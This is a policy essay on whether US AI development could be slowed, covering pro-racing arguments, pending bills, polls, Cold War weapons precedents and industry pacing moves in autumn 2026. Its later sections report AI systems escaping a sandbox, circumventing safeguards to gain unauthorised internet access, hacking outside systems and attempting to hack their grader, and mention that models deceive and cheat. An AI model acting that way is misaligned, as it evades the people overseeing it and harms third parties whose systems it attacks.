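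Economic leadership is the most likely replacement for the strategic case for racing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of the nation's "future prosperity" after a White House meeting in September 2026. But supporters of regulation can use the same argument. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act, promised that the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

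Jobs are a weaker replacement for the security argument. Data centres employ builders, but many workers fear that AI will take their jobs. About eight in ten American adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority in AI policy, so a politician who talked about jobs might strengthen the demand for a slowdown.

Medical benefits are a serious reason for speed, because people who are ill now may die before a delayed cure arrives. But a new drug needs years of human trials, and laboratories could keep using existing models during a slowdown. Delaying the next model by a few months would often add little to the total wait for a cure.

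The democratic-values argument for racing would probably remain largely persuasive. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI called for American-led AI to prevail over autocratic AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. A government could accept that China can't disarm the United States and still fear that China would sell surveillance systems around the world.

None of these arguments fully replaces the fear of a disarming strike, which could justify almost any risk. Officials can estimate lost growth and compare it with the damage from an accident. They already hear the economic and moral arguments, so repeating them more often might add little.

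### Governments that depend on AI investment

A government that came to rely on AI for growth might avoid strict rules even if it had no fear of China. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their planned capital expenditure by a quarter, spending would fall by almost 0.6 per cent of US GDP. If half of that money would have gone on imported chips and foreign sites, American output would fall directly by about 0.3 per cent. Few presidents would want a fall of that size in an election year, even though it would not amount to a recession. A fall in technology shares would also reduce the savings of millions of voters.

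The economy's dependence on AI may grow. Responsible Statecraft cites the Collingridge dilemma, David Collingridge's observation that a technology is easiest to regulate before people know its dangers and hardest once the economy relies on it. If analysts needed five years to agree about deterrence, officials might accept their conclusion but find that regulation had become too expensive.

A government could partly avoid this problem by slowing model improvement without restricting data centres, since unmet demand might keep much of the construction going.

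### The tools that could change company decisions

To slow a company down, a policy must prevent it from doing something, make speed less profitable or make waiting safer. The main tools do this in different ways:

| Tool | How it affects a company | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The company needs approval before it releases or uses a model | The agency lacks the staff to judge models properly |
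| Limits on development | Capabilities or computing power may grow only at a set rate | Capabilities are hard to measure and developers find other ways to improve |
| Liability | The company pays for more of the harm its models cause | Courts are slow and the company may go bankrupt first |
| Antitrust exemption | Competitors may agree to slow down together | No company has to agree |
| Withdrawal of support | The company loses federal land, quick permits or tax advantages | States or investors make up the loss |

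Licensing is the most direct way to delay a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once called for licences for powerful models, though that was before Washington turned against regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a check before release is effective only if the agency can keep up with every new model. The report suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

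Liability affects R, the term in the decision rule for the company's own expected loss from accidents. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm would give other obligations their force, but that turning the principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. Publishing a safety plan costs a company much less than paying for a disaster, so transparency rules, which pass more easily, may also slow companies less than liability would.

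A fine has to be large relative to a company's revenue to influence what it does. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory federal testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused testing or deployed a model without it. The minimum fine would have been roughly half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $184 million a day, though Biometric Update thought the penalty would hurt even the largest companies. The bill's ban on deploying untested models would have mattered far more than the minimum fine.

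An antitrust exemption would remove the legal obstacle to a joint slowdown and would be most useful to companies that only need assurance that their rivals would slow down too. Withdrawing federal support is quicker, because a president can do much of it without Congress. But a company with enough private money and a friendly state government could still build without it.

Companies also influence which tools legislators consider. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. A company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer a version that leaves most decisions to itself.

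### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

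| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main difference | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations check developers, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Could delay releases, with less effect on internal research |
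| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties | Could slow internal research as well as releases |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or limit inputs such as computing power. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time a developer improving ninefold a year would have improved 27-fold.

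The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. That version gave a new under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's new bill drops the override, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

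The sponsors rarely mention nuclear deterrence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) gave much the same reasons. Another bill would have the government monitor how AI improves itself, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to AI employees who had asked for help with pacing AI development. Visible failures have therefore already begun to persuade legislators to act, as a new security assessment would have to, though they have not yet produced a law.

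Congress has many ways to stop a bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators describe similar difficulty with their own proposals, including a ban on superintelligence. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump opposes AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

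For now the White House relies on promises. In September six companies agreed to outside audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore keep every promise without delaying a model.

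### Public opinion on the pace

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast and only 8 per cent said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said it was moving too fast, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. In another survey, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

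The public also gives competition with China a fairly low priority. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, and most said the same about growing the economy, but slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Better news about deterrence would therefore probably change voters' minds less than officials', since most voters already want AI development to go more slowly.

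But voters seldom choose a candidate because of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues and half of respondents thought it was moving too fast. An organisation that Bores founded commissioned the poll and had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. A legislator can ignore a majority that cares more about prices and health care, especially when a well-funded industry is focused almost entirely on AI. This may change by 2028, when Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI campaigns to far exceed that of the midterms.

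### From rules to slower development

A law can bind companies and still have a modest effect on progress. Suppose, as before, that a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain. If a law let computing power only double each year, the gain would be sixfold, and the developer would need 14.7 months to make a normal year's progress. If the law froze computing power, the developer would need 24 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

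Automated research could undo a limit on new chips. If AI made a developer's methods nine times as efficient each year, the developer would return to its normal pace even without new chips. A regulator would then have to limit automated research too, which is harder to check than chip deliveries.

Invented probabilities can give a rough estimate of how much delay the whole chain would produce. Suppose Congress has a 30 per cent chance of passing a law that delays frontier AI by six months, and that this would rise to 45 per cent if officials stopped fearing a disarming strike. The change would add 15 per cent of six months, or about 27 days, to the expected delay. If analysts had only a one-in-three chance of persuading officials, the added delay would fall to nine days. If economic arguments also replaced half of the lost security objection to the law, it would then fall to four or five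 days. Under the same assumptions, a law that delayed development by two years would add about 18 days.

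## Cold War programmes that lost their original rationale

Invented probabilities can show how doubts multiply between a security assessment and the pace of AI development, but not how governments behave. Cold War governments several times learned something that undercut a main reason for an expensive programme. The programme continued in three of the cases below and ended in two. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often programmes survive such news, but they do show who kept the surviving programmes going and why.

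### Minuteman after the missile gap

In the late 1950s many American politicians feared a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The fear helped justify Minuteman, a missile that the Air Force could keep in an underground silo and launch within minutes.

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. On 6 September 1961 the CIA wrote that even its reduced figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high", according to a document published by the State Department. Two weeks later *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the agencies that the State Department has also published, put the number at 10 to 25. The agencies had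 better evidence from missile tests and had positively identified launch sites for the first time. They explained the low number by saying that the Soviet Union had built only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs while it developed a smaller one.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
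| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The joint forecast was accurate. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working launchers, according to a later estimate in the State Department records.

The United States kept building up its nuclear forces. Days after the joint estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended another 100 Minutemen in silos, 50 mobile ones and six more submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Together with some missiles for bombers and tanker aircraft, these would need almost $2 billion in the 1963 budget, on top of $6.9 billion for earlier decisions. The Air Force wanted more bombers than McNamara did, and its Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen, according to Gresham, a writer on military history.

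By December 1963 Gordon, the US budget director, doubted that the United States needed to build missiles so fast. He wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that even on pessimistic assumptions, the 950 missiles already approved would virtually guarantee "assured destruction", the Pentagon's name for a secure second strike. The Pentagon still proposed 1,200 by mid-1969, and Gordon recommended reaching that total more slowly.

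The Air Force finally got 1,000 missiles. The journalist David Halberstam wrote that when White House aides argued that 450 would do, McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If this second-hand story is true, pressure from Congress and the armed forces accounted for about half of the planned force. The new intelligence may still have helped McNamara resist much larger requests.

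### Multiple warheads after the ABM Treaty

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. In public, US officials often defended MIRVs as a way to overwhelm anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was building such a system around Moscow. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two small defended sites.

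The United States began deploying MIRVs on Minuteman III in 1970 and on the Navy's Poseidon missile in 1971, and it continued after the treaty. Before deployment, the plan was for 500 Minuteman IIIs alongside 500 older single-warhead missiles, according to Time's *Busload of Megatons*. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, reports that the Air Force eventually converted 550 of its 1,000 missiles. That was 50 more than planned, even though the treaty may have reduced the need for MIRVs. The Air Force later gave 300 of the converted missiles a more powerful and accurate warhead.

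Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, recalled of MIRVs, "We did not really consider giving them up." Officials argued that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban on a weapon that only the Americans had tested. They also had other justifications. Krepon notes in *Why MIRV?* that John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had told Congress that MIRVs would strengthen the American position in arms talks. In June 1972 the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to link MIRVs to the next round of negotiations.

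However, defeating Soviet defences was probably not the original reason for MIRVs. Foster testified in 1968 that planners had found in 1961–62 that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, a problem that putting several warheads on each missile would solve. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird said funding had begun before the United States knew about the Moscow defences. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* also links the programme to a growing list of Soviet targets.

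McNamara had his own reasons for supporting MIRVs, which helped him argue that the missile defences the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted would be useless. They also helped him refuse the chiefs more missiles, since each one could now hit more targets. The chiefs had at first preferred a single large warhead, and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade them to accept MIRVs.

The treaty therefore removed the best-known reason for MIRVs but not the military one. Officials who want AI mainly for better intelligence or faster growth could likewise still want it after reassuring findings about submarines.

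The Soviet Union also deployed MIRVs after the treaty, starting in 1975. An American study, *MIRV* (1976), asked what could justify the expense when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences to defeat. The collapse of the Soviet Union eventually led to cuts in the American force. Washington moved to retire Peacekeeper, its ten-warhead missile, and withdrew the last one in 2005, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

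### Two opposite decisions on biological weapons

The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, partly so that it could retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The new information behind his decision came from a policy review requested by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, not from a discovery about the Soviet Union. The review mainly found that the weapons were unreliable and added little for a country that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons.

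Nixon probably had reasons for giving up biological weapons besides their lack of military use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret field trials had shown how many people such weapons could kill. It suggests that Nixon wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that he was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up weapons that his generals did not need could benefit him diplomatically.

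The programme was also fairly easy to close. It was small compared with the missile programmes, no large manufacturer depended on it, and the government began converting some of the laboratories to cancer research.

The Soviet Union made the opposite choice at almost the same time. It decided between 1969 and 1971 to create new biological weapons by genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Its main rival had already given them up, yet the Soviet Union was starting the largest biological weapons programme in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme involved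 five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, was one of the two men who did most to bring this about. He wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas doesn't vouch for the quotation, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate.

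The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the existing programme since the 1950s. Some of his colleagues argued that the programme had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Much the same argument had prevailed in Washington, but it failed in Moscow because Smirnov had an organisation to defend and a scientist could promise him something new.

Many Soviet officials also did not believe Nixon. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet scientists that the American programme continued in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. Nobody can say how much the leaders' suspicion mattered compared with the lobbying, because the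 Soviet government's records remain secret and the scientists who later described the programme did not know what its leaders discussed.

American and Chinese officials could react the same way to good news about deterrence. If one country said it had slowed its AI research, the other could see fewer model releases but might suspect that its rival was still improving its models in secret.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

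American physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983. It would have sent protons around a 52-mile tunnel in Texas and smashed them together, mainly to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The collider was not a weapon, but Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that since the atomic bomb, governments had treated particle physics as insurance against a surprise Soviet discovery. The Reagan administration also wanted to recover the lead in the field from Europe.

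In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build the collider. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Six months later the House voted 232 to 181 to stop the project, but the Senate rescued it. In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 against it, and this time Congress cancelled it. The share of voting members who supported the collider fell from 78 to 34 per cent in just over four years. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug some 15 miles of tunnel.

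Senator Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, said he would have continued to fund the collider if it had improved national security in a scientific competition with a power like the Soviet Union, but that there was no longer such a threat.

The collider had other troubles by then. Its estimated cost had risen from $5.9 billion to almost $11 billion, and Congress was trying to reduce a large deficit. The government had expected $1.7 billion from other countries, but by 1992 only India had pledged anything, $50 million in equipment and other in-kind contributions. *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics wrote days after the cancellation, stresses these problems and poor bookkeeping, and doesn't list the end of the Cold War among the causes.

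Later historians attribute the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider partly to the end of the Cold War. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, paid special attention to this cause. Riordan (2016) still counted it among the main causes, but had concluded that the project was too large and expensive for one country to pursue.

The collider was most likely cancelled because Congress took objections to it more seriously once the Soviet rivalry had ended. Rising costs alone don't explain the decision. According to a physicist named Kirk, cited by the American Physical Society, other large physics projects had doubled in cost during their design and still received the money to finish. The space station also survived in 1993 despite many of the same problems.

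### Domestic reasons for continuing

The political scientist Kurth (1984) distinguishes strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations for the weapons a government buys, and tests them on the major American weapons decisions from Kennedy to Nixon. His best-known idea is the "follow-on imperative". As a large contractor finishes one weapon, the government orders another from it, often a similar one, to keep its factories and engineers busy. Under a related "bail-out imperative", the government places orders with a contractor in financial trouble.

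Boeing built the first Minuteman, then Minuteman II and III, and Lockheed built Polaris, then Poseidon and Trident. These programmes fit this pattern, but a government replacing ageing missiles also has good reason to hire the company that built the last ones. The timing of orders is better evidence. If orders come when a production line is about to fall idle, whatever the rival is doing, the follow-on imperative explains them better than strategy does.

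Bureaucratic politics is a second explanation. Government agencies protect their budgets and traditional tasks, as Smirnov did. They can also obstruct a weapon. Garwin recalled that the Air Force repeatedly cancelled the air-launched cruise missile because it threatened the case for the new B-1 bomber.

Politicians have electoral incentives as well. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana opposed the Super Collider until General Dynamics promised to build its magnets in his state, and then became its most important defender. Most of the procurement money went to just five states, so most members of the House had little to lose by cancelling the collider. The space station supported more jobs in more places. The Senate voted 57 to 42 in September 1993 to keep the collider, even though those five states have ten of the 100 senators. It probably helped that Johnston chaired both the committee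 and the subcommittee responsible for the project.

The physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, thought that technology itself drove such programmes. He argued in 1972 that so many separate projects had contributed to MIRVs, including a rocket stage for launching several satellites, that stopping one would only have diverted the work elsewhere. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that somebody also had to want the weapon and pay for it, since Soviet engineers had shown a comparable ability in their early Venus probes but the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs for more than a decade.

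### The case for action and reaction

Many strategists would attribute most of this record to states arming in response to what their rivals have or might soon have, rather than to contractors or elections. In their view, a prudent government doesn't stop just because one estimate has become more reassuring.

Minuteman is their best example. The analysts who concluded in September 1961 that there was no missile gap still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought they could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The finding improved the assessment of the current balance much more than the outlook. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), analysts judged that the Soviet Union was not trying to match American numbers but was far from willing to accept inferiority. By May 1972 the Soviet Union had reached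 parity, according to an official Defense Department history, and was developing accurate missiles with MIRVs that would threaten Minuteman in its silos.

The same logic explains why the Superconducting Super Collider lost support after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also explains some of the Soviet biological weapons programme, if Soviet leaders believed they were responding to a secret American one.

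The later Soviet build-up is weak evidence that the American one was necessary, because the American build-up may have caused it. The Pentagon planned to have 600 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, when the Soviet Union had far fewer ICBMs, and Soviet leaders had strong reason to try to catch up. Mutual reaction also explains why both countries built missiles better than it explains how many they built. Fear of future Soviet missiles could have justified 450 Minutemen, 1,000 or 10,000, and the choice depended heavily on what Congress and the armed forces would accept.

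An assessment that no current system can find submarines might therefore have little effect on AI development. Officials would still ask about the next system, and keep developing AI as insurance.

### One paymaster or many

All five programmes depended on public money, as Apollo and the American supersonic airliner did, so a president or Congress could end them. Nobody else would have paid for the Super Collider, because it would have produced nothing to sell.

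If Minuteman and MIRVs could outlast a main argument for them when only the state was paying for them, privately funded AI should be even more likely to outlast the fear of a disarming strike. AI companies also have something like a follow-on imperative, since a chipmaker or data centre builder needs a new order when the last one is complete and doesn't have to persuade a legislature to place it.

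Nixon could close the biological weapons programme by ordering his own officials to do so, but a president who wanted to slow AI development would have to restrain several companies, and some of the work might move abroad.

Private funding makes AI development more fragile in one respect. The armed forces could keep a missile for decades without selling or using it, whereas a developer that lost its customers would soon have to cut its research. Investors can also withdraw much faster than Congress, which took more than a year to cancel the collider after the House first voted against it. A commercial disappointment could therefore slow AI more abruptly than the history of Minuteman would suggest, even if governments still saw a strategic case for racing.

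## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026 and what followed

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI called for slower progress, and the two leading American developers held back some of their own work. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and models had broken into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No new finding about submarines or missile defence prompted the appeals. The episode can therefore show how far the pressures for speed give way when people fear accidents more, but it can't directly show what would happen if governments stopped fearing a disarming strike.

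### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by 19 September. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

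The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

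A company could endorse this request while giving up almost nothing, so the letter is little evidence of who would accept a real delay. It is better evidence that insiders feel the pressure, although they have a motive to call it irresistible, since that excuses their own part in the race. They named companies and countries together and did not say which kind of competition mattered more.

Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Such common knowledge would help companies in an assurance game. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that pacing would work only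 internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed down alone. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI cited security and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) as its reasons.

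### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

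He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how those faults arise. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

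1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
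3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

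This is a milder form of the strategic case for racing, since it allows companies to slow down until their lead runs out. But that lead is shorter than the delay Amodei hoped for. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so using up the whole lead would hardly allow a one-year delay, let alone two years. A longer delay would require either China's participation or a longer American lead, which is one reason he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. A government that no longer feared a disarming strike could also allow a longer delay by accepting a smaller lead, though Amodei's other worries about China would remain.

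### The endorsements and Sacks's challenge

Three rival executives endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. At 12:30, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

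*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Their positions match the interests of cloud companies and chipmakers, but that doesn't prove either man was thinking about revenue.

None of the endorsements set a speed or a date. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. Executives who wanted light audits could therefore publicly agree with those who wanted a real limit on progress.

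David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

Accepting Sacks's challenge would make a company's calls to slow down more believable, because slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. A refusal would prove much less, because a company in an assurance game might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

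Political pressure makes the executives' motives harder to judge. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

### The summit and the White House accord

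Trump hosted Xi on a state visit in September. The White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in his November essay. Either government could use such a hotline to warn the other about an escaped model or to explain that an attack was an accident, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

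Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Beijing had already objected to Amodei's terms, so neither government was pursuing the third step of his plan beyond the hotline.

At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

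1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

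The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense but creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The outside auditors resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, but none of the four layers limits the rate of progress. Huang could sign the accord less than three weeks after opposing a slowdown. An audit might still delay a model if the auditors found a serious fault and the company chose to wait.

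According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as the end of the job. On the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, an internal team of the kind the accord requires can find a danger and still fail to persuade executives.

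### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused training again in September, and this time also paused testing of its most capable models. An internal model had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and called for shared rules.

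Both companies nevertheless released new flagship models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November. The releases show that two months after agreeing to pace frontier development, neither company was willing to leave the market to the other. Research may still have slowed, since much of the work on these models had probably taken place before the September appeals.

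On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

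Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. The transfer may be a bigger sacrifice for the company than the delay, since experienced researchers are hard to replace.

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use it for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei calls this restriction an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

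| Step | Company | What it holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in August and September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and in September testing too | Sales and product launches |
| Delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Other research and sales of existing models |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The same research with older models |
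| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nothing directly | All development |

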